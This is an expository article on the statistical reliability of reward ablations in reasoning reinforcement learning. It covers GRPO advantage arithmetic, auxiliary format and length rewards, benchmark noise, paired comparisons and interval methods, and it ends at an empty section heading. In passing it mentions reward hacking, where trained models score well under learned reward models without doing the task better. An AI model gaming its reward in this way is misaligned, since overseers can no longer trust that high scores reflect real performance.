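# Statistical reliability of reward ablations in reasoning reinforcement learning

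## What a reward ablation in reasoning training compares

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, such as a maths question. The program compares each final answer with the known solution, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe in which a correct answer earns a fixed reward and any other answer earns nothing.

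An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Researchers often add auxiliary rewards to it, such as a bonus for a required layout, a penalty for length or a score for each step of the reasoning. Researchers who propose an auxiliary reward usually support it with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one component of a training recipe and keeps the rest fixed. Typically, the model trained with the auxiliary reward scores a few points higher on some benchmark, and they attribute the difference to that reward.

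The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, became a standard test for reasoning models. It has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. An improvement of three points may therefore come from a single question that the model happened to get right on that run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) makes the effect of a single question a central part of its case against many published gains.

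### How a reward turns into an update

*ReSyn* (2026) gives a plain description of the training loop: draw a question, sample a group of answers from the model, let the checking program assign each a 1 or a 0, and take a gradient step that favours the answers with positive reward. Algorithms differ in how they convert those rewards into a push on the model. The one that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question:

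advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an answer (the word fragments the model generates) more probable when the answer's advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative.

The table shows four hypothetical cases for a group of five answers to a hard question, with a reward bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting.

| Group of five answers | Rewards | Advantages |
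|---|---|---|
| All wrong, outcome reward only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All wrong, one well formatted, with bonus | 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| One correct, outcome reward only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| One correct and well formatted, one wrong but well formatted, with bonus | 1.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.99, −0.32, −0.56, −0.56, −0.56 |

With the outcome reward alone, five wrong answers all score the group mean, so the question contributes no reward-driven update. The standard deviation is also zero, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. If one of the five earns a format bonus of 0.1, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.04, so that answer's advantage is (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.04 = 2. A correct answer in its place would have received the same advantage. A bonus of 0.01 would have had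 nearly the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *GDPO* with groups of two, where rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce identical advantages. Their figures imply that they divide by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation. With that divisor, the 2 and −0.5 above become 1.79 and −0.45, but the second and third rows still match.

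When the group does contain a correct answer, as in the last row, the bonus matters much less, softening the penalty on a well-formatted wrong answer from −0.5 to −0.32. The influence of a "small" auxiliary reward therefore depends on the training questions. When the answers to a question are all wrong or all right, the auxiliary term alone determines what the model learns from it. Liu and colleagues also observe that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one whatever weights the designers chose.

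*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more severe case in agents that act over many steps. The added reward scored the model's predictions of its next observation. Its total over an episode stayed bounded, but it could still dominate the advantages because GRPO divided by the spread of the single-step values. Training collapsed in every arm across a tenfold range of settings.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The lone well-formatted answer then gets an advantage of 0.08, against 0.8 for a lone correct one, so the bonus keeps its intended proportion. But according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this also reduces the weight of questions that the model almost always fails but occasionally solves, which may be worth learning from. Two papers' tests of the same 0.1 bonus can therefore be quite different experiments if they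 use different versions of GRPO.

### Format, length and step-level rewards

The simplest format reward is the one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The two parts have equal weight. The format part checks whether the model has put its reasoning between designated opening and closing tags.

Length rewards come in more shapes. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) draws a target length for each problem, for example 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, states it in the prompt, and penalises the distance from it:

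reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

With α at 0.0001, to pick a convenient value, a miss of 2,000 tokens costs 0.2. The approach largely follows Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, who wanted users to be able to set how long a model thinks. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another formula, due to Arora and Zanette, which penalises only correct answers:

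reward = correctness × (1 − α × f(length))

Correctness is 1 or 0, and f is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as an answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same question. At the average length, f is 0.5. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9, one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.85, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any length. Setting α to 0 gives the plain outcome reward, which makes the outcome-only comparison easy to build.

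Both formulas are called length rewards, but they differ when every answer in a group is wrong. The INTELLECT-2 penalty still ranks the answers by how close they are to the target length, while the Arora and Zanette penalty leaves all their rewards at zero.

Step-level rewards address a different weakness. An outcome reward gives every token of a wrong answer the same negative advantage, including the tokens of nine good steps before the slip in the tenth. *DeepSeekMath* tried what it calls process supervision, in which a second model scores the end of each reasoning step. The method normalises these scores by the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group, and then sets

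advantage of a token = sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps

If a solution has three steps with normalised scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.2, tokens in the first step get 0.3, those in the second get −0.7 and those in the third get −1.2. In *DeepSeekMath*, the step scores replace a single score at the end. When a recipe adds them to an outcome reward instead, they count as an auxiliary reward.

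Much of the doubt about whether these additions are needed comes from *DeepSeek-R1*. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards alone, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to judge final answers or single steps. It had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking (the trained model finds ways to score well without doing the task better), and retraining them takes additional computation. If checking answers by rule can improve a model that much, a learned step-level score is worth using only if it adds something beyond those rules.

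R1-Zero's reward is not quite outcome-only, though. The report's introduction describes the reward as based solely on correct final answers, but its section on reward design includes a format reward at equal weight. Separating the format reward's contribution from the headline result requires an ablation.

### Arms, evaluation runs and training seeds

Each version of the recipe in such an experiment is an arm. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) provide a fairly clean example in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool, with GRPO in groups of five, and varied only the reward. One arm gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words. The third also gave partial credit, but with a minimum of 0.1 for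 well-formed answers, so a well-formed answer with no overlap received 0.1 instead of 0, while one with an overlap score of 0.5 still received 0.5.

Only the format floor is an auxiliary reward in the sense used here, since going from exact match to partial credit changes the outcome reward itself. Measuring the floor's effect requires comparing the two partial-credit arms, because the floored arm differs from the exact-match arm in both the floor and the outcome reward.

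The usual score for an arm is pass@1, the share of questions the model answers correctly when it samples one answer to each. Because sampling is random, the score changes from one pass over the benchmark (an evaluation run) to the next, and careful papers average over several runs. *DeepSeek-R1* averages over 64 answers per question on AIME, while *GRPO-VPS* (2026), which compares a step-level method with outcome-only arms, averages over 4 runs, citing the high variance of reasoning models. On AIME 2024, 64 runs give 1,920 graded answers, so one more correct answer moves the average by only 0.05 points, but those answers still cover just 30 questions.

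A training seed is the random number that fixes data order, sampling and initialisation in one training run. Jayadas and colleagues used three seeds for each of their three arms, producing nine trained models. For a given seed, the training questions came in the same order in all three arms, so a reader can compare the arms seed by seed.

Many papers also use "seed" for the random number behind an evaluation run, as Hochlehnert and colleagues do when they recommend averaging over at least ten seeds. "Averaged over ten seeds" can therefore mean that researchers evaluated one model ten times or that they trained ten models. Repeated evaluation gives a better estimate of one model's score, but it doesn't show whether a second training run with the same reward would have produced an equally good model. That matters in a reward ablation because a claim about a reward is about the training recipe,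 not one trained model.

A reported difference between two arms can therefore come from several places besides the reward:

- The benchmark holds these particular questions, and another equally suitable set might favour the other arm (data noise).
- A model gives different answers to the same question on different occasions (prediction noise).
- Two training runs of one recipe end in different models (training noise).
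- The evaluation settings may suit one arm better. Hochlehnert and colleagues found scores sensitive to the randomness of sampling, the wording of the prompt, the hardware and the evaluation software, sometimes by several points.

Repeating the evaluation reduces only the prediction noise. Jayadas and colleagues removed random sampling from their evaluation by always taking the most probable next token, and the three seeds of each arm still had different final scores.

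### What the auxiliary reward is supposed to improve

"The reward helps" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often gets presented as evidence for another.

The most common claim is that one arm reaches higher final accuracy than another. Accuracy here is pass@1 on questions outside the training data, measured after the same number of training steps in every arm.

To show that one arm learns faster, a study needs to report how many steps, or how much computation, each arm takes to reach a score fixed beforehand. Two arms can reach the same final score even if one took half the time, and if the experiment stops early, the faster arm will appear more accurate. Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. They compared runs at 180 steps, when several were still improving, and could not rule out that the exact-match reward was only slower to take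 effect.

Another claim is that a reward makes training more stable, meaning that fewer runs collapse. Liu and colleagues describe a partial collapse in which the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps of GRPO training with two summed rewards. A single pair of curves, one smooth and one collapsing, is weak evidence of how often either recipe fails. Measuring that requires a definition of collapse and a count over many training seeds.

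Finally, an auxiliary reward may be meant to make answers shorter or better formed. Studies of these rewards measure token counts or the share of answers that meet the requirement, and report accuracy alongside. For example, DeepSeek later added a reward for language consistency, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese. In an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, consistency held steady with the reward and deteriorated without it. With the reward, maths scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read, which seems a good reason but is unrelated to better reasoning.

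Comparing average training reward across arms cannot settle any of these claims, because the arms' rewards are on different scales. Early in the training of Jayadas and colleagues' models, the three arms had nearly equal exact-match rates, at 4.5 to 4.8%, but the average reward was 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with partial credit and 0.113 with partial credit plus the floor. Later, at one seed, the floored arm had the lowest peak exact-match rate of the three during training but the highest peak reward, because it received 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers.

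## Measuring how far a benchmark score moves by chance

A single model's benchmark score contains data noise, from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, from the sampling of answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures the two separately across many benchmarks and pairs of models. He builds on Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who applied standard experimental statistics to language-model scores. Miller also recommended averaging over repeated answers to each question but, as Wang notes, gave no data on how much this helps.

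### Data noise and prediction noise

Mark each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The model has some probability p_i of answering question i correctly, and p is the average of these probabilities over the benchmark. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single mark splits into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

p(1 − p) = average of (p_i − p)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

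The data variance is large when the model finds some questions much easier than others, because the score then depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. The prediction variance is large when the model gets many questions right on some attempts and wrong on others.

On a toy benchmark of four questions, a model answers correctly with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Half of this is data variance, (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125, which comes entirely from the first and last questions. The other 0.125 is prediction variance, which comes entirely from the middle two.

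The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that the model would get with unlimited questions and attempts. For N questions and K evaluation runs averaged together, it is

standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

More runs shrink only the prediction term, while more questions shrink both.

Researchers who keep the mark for every question in every run can estimate both parts. The variance of the marks within each question, averaged over the questions, gives the prediction variance. The variance of the question averages overestimates the data variance, because the averages also differ by chance. For example, if every p_i were 0.5, the data variance would be zero, but the question averages after five runs would still differ. Wang subtracts this chance variation, which he estimates as the average within-question variance divided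 by K − 1. Without the correction, his estimates from five runs on MATH500 (a benchmark of 500 maths problems) were off by about 70%, and adding questions did not help.

### Twenty evaluation runs of nine models

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of nine models 20 times on AIME 2024, on MATH500 and on AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions from an easier American contest. Six of the models had 1.5 billion parameters and three had 7 billion. Only the random seed for sampling changed between runs, so the experiment measured only prediction noise. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 on AMC 2023.

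They then looked at how stable the average becomes as the number of runs grows from one to ten. It varied a great deal with one or two runs and much less with ten, so they ask for at least ten. They also ask for the standard deviation alongside the mean. Prediction noise keeps falling beyond ten runs, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. Ten runs leave 32% of the single-run noise, and the 64 runs in DeepSeek-R1's AIME evaluation leave 12.5%.

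The paper's text gives the standard deviation across runs as 5 to 15 percentage points, which needs correction. The variance of the mark on one question is at most 0.25, so if the model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The limit is 7.9 points on 40 questions and 2.2 on 500. The figure of 15 makes more sense as the distance between the best and worst runs, since 20 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points span about 15 points on average. The standard deviations that Hochlehnert and colleagues list for AIME 2024 elsewhere in the paper range from 0 to 8.9 points, within the limit for 30 questions.

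The same limit can be used to check any reported standard deviation. One small RL-trained model has a reported score of 12.0 ± 6.5 on MATH500 over three runs, but independent sampling would give a standard deviation of at most about 1.5. Something besides the sampled answers probably changed between those runs.

### A worked example on AIME 2024

Hochlehnert and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation between runs of 4.8 points. The rest of this example is calculated from those two figures.

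- Total noise of one run: √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30) = 8.3 points
- Prediction noise of one run: 4.8 points
- Data noise: √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points
- Total noise of a ten-run average: √(6.7² + 4.8²/10) = 6.9 points

Averaging ten runs instead of using one lowers the standard error from 8.3 to 6.9 points. Averaging 64 runs would lower it to about 6.7, and more runs would not lower it further, because every run uses the same 30 questions. A paper that divides the standard deviation between runs by √10 would report an uncertainty of 1.5 points for this model, which is correct for these 30 questions but far too small for contest problems in general.

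Treating the ten runs as 300 independent questions is just as wrong. That gives a standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713 / 300), or 2.6 points, as if each run had used a different contest.

The split between the two kinds of noise is rough here because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The observed 4.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3.3 to nearly the 8.3-point ceiling. The single-run total doesn't depend on the split. Question-level marks would give a much better estimate. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, estimates of prediction noise (expressed as a variance) were about 500 times as variable when computed from the five final scores as when computed from the individual marks.

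### What pairing by question recovers

An ablation measures the difference between two arms, which can be more precise than either score. Suppose both arms have the same probabilities of answering correctly on the toy benchmark: 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the arms are tested on different sets of questions of this kind, the variance of the difference per question is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they are tested on the same questions and compared question by question, the data variance cancels because each question's difficulty affects both scores equally. This leaves only the prediction variance of the two arms, 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

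This is also p(1 − p), the total variance of one arm alone. Wang finds that the same relation holds approximately for most benchmarks and pairs of models he examined:

variance of a paired difference ≈ p(1 − p) per question

The standard error of a paired difference is then about the same as that of a single score, while that of an unpaired difference would be 1.4 times as large. Wang explains that a model's success probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, roughly following a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. If two models share those probabilities and answer independently, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is exactly p(1 − p). The rule is useful for judging other people's papers because it requires only the score and the number of questions. It assumes one answer per question, and Wang found exceptions, such as multiple-choice tests on which models score close to random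 guessing.

He works the numbers for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
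| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The last column gives the smallest observed difference that is statistically significant. The minimum detectable effect is larger, because a true difference equal to the threshold will produce a significant result only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or about 15 points in the first row.

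The combination works so well because prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, Wang found that the paired data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. In the AIME example above, data noise is larger (6.7 points against 4.8), but those figures are for a single model's score. Most of the 6.7 points comes from some contest questions being much harder than others, and this variation largely cancels when two arms are compared on the same questions.

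How much of it cancels depends on how similar the arms are. The next table extends the arithmetic to two arms that each score near 28.7% on AIME 2024 with 4.8 points of prediction noise. Each entry is the difference, in points, needed for p < 0.05 under the normal approximation, given the correlation between the two arms' success probabilities across the questions.

| Comparison | 1 run per arm | 10 runs per arm | 64 runs per arm |
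|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 22.9 | 19.1 | 18.7 |
| Paired, correlation 0.75 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 14.6 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Paired, correlation 1 | 13.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.75 roughly reproduces Wang's rule for single runs. Two arms that start from the same model and differ only in a small reward term may well correlate more strongly, though this would need to be confirmed with data from an actual ablation. Even at a correlation of 0.9, a three-point gain on AIME 2024 stays well below the threshold with 64 runs per arm. The gain could exceed the threshold only if the reward shifted scores on all the questions by nearly the same amount, which is unlikely.

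Pairing requires no extra runs, since nearly every ablation already tests both arms on the same questions, but it does require the score for each question. If a paper reports only averages and standard deviations, readers cannot compute the correlation and have to fall back on the rule of thumb.

Wang also gives an example close to a reward ablation, comparing two training runs that start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher than the other at every step. When he resampled the questions separately for each run, the gap was not statistically significant. Resampling the same questions for both runs gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Also averaging each question's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. The first two analyses would therefore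 have missed a real difference. But the comparison has only one training run on each side, so it can't measure training noise.

Averaging over enough answers per question makes a difference of any size statistically significant, so researchers still have to decide how large a difference matters. The average can also reflect consistency more than ability. In one of Wang's examples, one model answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, but both score 100% if they sample many answers and submit the most common one. Reinforcement learning may well make a model's answers more consistent, so a real gain in averaged pass@1 doesn't necessarily mean that the model can solve problems it previously couldn't.

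### When data noise can be left out

If only these particular questions matter, data noise is irrelevant. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public, and important open problems, where one solution is enough. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) comes close to such a case. Its online experiments adapt a model to the AIME 2026 questions without showing it the answers, then test it on AIME 2026 and other benchmarks. Claiming that the adaptation raised the score on those 30 questions requires accounting only for prediction noise. But claims about rewards are nearly always broader, such as that the auxiliary score would help on next year's contest, and these must account for data noise too.

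Data noise also matters less when it is small relative to prediction noise in the paired comparison. In the SWE-bench Verified example, it was about a sixth as large. When data noise is that small, the scatter along a training curve is a fair guide to the uncertainty. Averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the prediction noise to about the level of the data noise, and the combined standard error would be √2/6, or about 0.24, of the original prediction noise. Researchers still have to estimate the data noise before ignoring it. Two curves may stay apart for hundreds of steps, but they are scored on the same questions at every step, so their separation can't show that another set of questions would give the same order.

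### Intervals for 30 questions

The thresholds so far multiply a standard error by 1.96, which assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption when there are many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of marks for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed questions, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

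The cause is that the formula estimates the variance from the score itself, as p(1 − p). A model that gets every question wrong has an estimated variance of zero, so its interval has no width. When the score is slightly above zero, the interval extends to negative scores. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in real data, including first attempts at the second of the two 15-question papers that make up AIME 2025.

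For one run of one model, they recommend the Wilson interval, which asks which true accuracies are compatible with the observed score and uses the variance that each of those accuracies would imply. With z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = (z/2N) × √(4Np(1 − p) + z²) / (1 + z²/N)

For a benchmark of 30 questions, the two formulas give these 95% intervals:

| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson |
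|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 2 | −2.3% to 15.6% | 1.8% to 21.3% |
| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

A Bayesian interval works about equally well. It starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, which gives a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution after S correct answers out of N, and takes the middle 95%. For no correct answers out of 30, it runs from 0.1% to 11.2%. The result depends on the starting assumption, which is one objection to Bayesian methods. Bowyer and colleagues answer that their assumption is deliberately uninformative, and that their intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation when they simulated models with mostly high or mostly low accuracies.

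This problem arises in current work on rewards. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains models without known answers and includes an arm without its "soft reward". For its own method on one model, it reports a score of 0.21 ± 0.4 on AIME 2025, so the lower end is below zero. The 0.21% fits one correct answer across 16 runs of 30 questions (1 in 480). In that case, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.8 points, and 1.96 × 0.8 / √16 ≈ 0.4. The ± therefore seems to be a normal interval for the average of the runs, which also leaves out data noise.

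The choice of formula matters much less for scores in the middle of the scale. At nine correct answers out of 30, both intervals are more than 30 points wide, and no formula would make them narrow. Wang accepts the normal approximation above about 100 questions, which seems reasonable for a rough reading of a published table.

The normal approximation to the sign test can overstate the significance of a difference between two arms on a small benchmark. Suppose one arm solves four AIME questions that the other misses and loses none, a gain of 13 points. The sign test counts only the questions where the arms differ, and the approximation divides the net gain by the square root of the number of such questions. This gives 4/√4 = 2, which is just significant at the 5% level. The exact test gives a p-value of 12.5%, the probability that four fair coins all land the same way. Getting below 5% would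 take six gains and no losses, so with one run per arm, no gain under 20 points on AIME can be significant by the exact sign test.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the paired comparison. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from broad starting distributions, and weights each combination by how well it fits the observed marks. The weighted draws give an interval for the difference and the probability that one arm is better. In their simulations with few questions, every non-Bayesian method fell well short of its stated coverage. Ignoring the pairing and drawing from the two Beta distributions separately is easier and acceptable, but usually gives a wider interval.

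None of these formulas applies directly to averages over several runs, because ten answers to one question can't be treated as answers to ten different questions. Bowyer and colleagues address a similar problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. They give each passage its own success probability and estimate how much these probabilities vary. In that setting, only the Bayesian method built on this structure had the right coverage at all sizes. The same model should suit repeated runs, with each question treated as a passage.

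### The benchmarks in recent reward ablations

Reward-design papers from 2026 still rely heavily on AIME. The table lists the benchmarks that several of them use, plus a larger AIME set from a related study. The last column applies Wang's rule to two arms that each have one run and score near 50%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Value of one question | Paired difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
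| AIME, one year | 30 | 3.3 points | 17.9 points |
| HMMT 2026 | 33 | 3.0 points | 17.1 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points | 15.5 points |
| AMC, larger set | 83 | 1.2 points | 10.8 points |
| AIME, 120 problems | 120 | 0.8 points | 8.9 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | 7.0 points |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 points | 5.9 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.4 points |

HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Some of the question counts are inferred from published scores. The scores in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* are consistent with five runs on tests of 30, 33, 272 and 198 questions. The AMC scores in *Don't Peek at the Answer* are consistent with an 83-question test but not a 40-question one, so two papers that both report "AMC" may be using tests with quite different noise.

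An average over several benchmarks can still be noisy if small benchmarks count as much as large ones. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which removes the step-quality, penalty and length terms of its reward in turn, tests on GPQA, MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with eight runs for each AIME set. It weights the four equally, so one AIME question counts nearly 17 times as much as one MATH500 question. Its plain GRPO arm averages 55.8. If half of the variance on AIME is prediction noise, as Wang's Beta model implies, that average has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the 60 AIME questions account for about 85% of its variance. Three of the ablated arms average 58.8, 61.0 and 63.3. Pairing the arms' results by question would make the differences between them more precise than 2.6 points suggests, but how much more depends on the question-level scores.

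In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, a handful of answers is enough to produce the main reported gain. One arm, which learns from preference pairs chosen by an auxiliary score, gains 0.91 points on average over four benchmarks. A control with random auxiliary scores gains 0.09. The two arms use different training objectives, so comparing them does not cleanly test the score. On HMMT 2026, they score 11.52% and 7.88%, a gap of six correct answers out of 165. Averaged over the four benchmarks, that gap adds 0.91 points, as much as the whole reported gain.

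Wang prefers to combine benchmarks by their z-scores, each of which is a difference divided by its standard error. With equal weights, the combined z-score is the sum of the separate ones divided by the square root of their number. A three-point difference on MATH500 then rightly counts for more than one on AIME, because its standard error is smaller. He also suggests checking whether the separate z-scores agree before combining them.

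Small benchmarks can also hide a difference. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) varies the weight of a step-level reward between 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and describes performance on AIME as stable. With a single year's 30 questions, ten runs per arm and a correlation of 0.9, scores at two weights could differ by six or seven points without being significantly different. In that setting, "stable" would mean only that no large effect appeared.

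*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses larger tests. It removes reward components one at a time on tasks such as finding the claims in a scientific argument. Its accuracies are all multiples of 0.25, which is consistent with 400 graded answers per task. Removing the answer reward cut accuracy on claim detection from 84.75% to 61.50%, far more than sampling could explain. Removing the format reward cut accuracy to 75.50% but raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed claims against false alarms, from 82.48 to 85.27. The standard errors above don't apply to F1 because it is not an average of marks. Bowyer and colleagues instead simulate the counts of hits, misses and false alarms and compute F1 from each draw.

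In contest mathematics, the simplest remedy is to pool problems from several years. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems to study which of a trained model's token choices account for its gain over the base model. Using that many problems halves both kinds of noise relative to a single year.

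## Keeping decoding, prompts and grading the same for both rewards

Repeating an evaluation averages out prediction noise, but every repeat uses the same prompt, temperature, token limit and grader. If one of these settings lowers both arms' scores equally, the difference between them stays the same. If it lowers one arm's score more, the extra loss becomes part of the measured effect of the reward:

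measured gain = true gain + (effect of the setting on the auxiliary arm − effect of the setting on the outcome-only arm)

This problem is especially likely to affect format and length rewards because they change the layout and length of a model's answers. Both can affect the score through the grader and the token limit.

Hochlehnert and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured how much scores moved, as did Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation is All You Need*. The table gives the largest changes across their models and benchmarks, so those in a typical ablation should be smaller.

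| Setting changed | Swing in points | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | up to 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Compute cluster | up to 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Evaluation software | up to 4.5 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Order of options in GPQA Diamond | mostly above 5 | Sun and colleagues |
| Version of the AIME dataset | up to 3.9 | Sun and colleagues |
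| Instruction before or after the question | under 2 | Sun and colleagues |
| Splitting the model over two GPUs | under 2 | Sun and colleagues |

The last two rows are hard to distinguish from chance. Sun and colleagues averaged 64 runs per setting, and an exact rerun changed their scores by 0 to 1.4 points. They list the score of every run of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, and those scores have a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The difference between two 64-run averages would therefore have a standard error of about one point.

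### Prompt template and question text

A chat template is the standard text and markers that surround a question when it reaches the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with a maths instruction inside the template, with the template alone, and with the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did best with both the template and the instruction, and consistently lost accuracy without a template. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better on the bare question.

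Two arms of an ablation usually start from the same model, but training can change how much each depends on the prompt, so a shared evaluation template can still favor one arm. Suppose the training prompt asks for the final answer in a box and the evaluation prompt does not. A model trained with a format bonus may box its answers anyway, while a model trained only on outcomes may stop doing so, and the grader then finds fewer of the second model's answers. Evaluating with the training prompt avoids this mismatch. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a single template for all its training and evaluation runs, with one exception for the base model.

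The question text can differ too, because some versions of AIME leave out the drawing code for the diagrams. Sun and colleagues found that scores were usually higher with the complete figures.

Some evaluation code for GPQA Diamond always lists the correct answer as option A. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 40.3% with this ordering, compared with the 33.8% that DeepSeek reports, although other settings may also have differed. A bias toward the first option would raise the score without reflecting knowledge of science. Training may change that bias, so the models trained with each reward should be tested on the same shuffled options.

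### Temperature and top_p

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high logits:

probability of a token ∝ exp(logit / T)

If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1 and 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The top_p setting restricts the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

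Hochlehnert and colleagues tested temperature in steps of 0.1 with top_p at 0.9, and top_p with temperature at 0.8. Accuracy generally rose with both, but some of the variation is prediction noise. With the standard error of 1.5 points from the earlier AIME example, eleven ten-run averages would span nearly 5 points by chance, and the largest span among nine models would be wider. Noise could therefore explain much of the 8-point span for top_p, but probably not the 15-point span for temperature.

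Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and top_p values from 0.8 to 1 in one survey of published AIME results, so scores copied from different papers are rarely comparable.

Even when both arms use the same temperature, the measured difference between them can depend on which temperature is chosen. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens, and one reward may do this more than the other. The more concentrated model loses little accuracy when the temperature rises from 0.6 to 1, while the other picks unlikely tokens more often. An auxiliary reward could then show a gain at T = 1 that mostly disappears at 0.6.

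### The token limit

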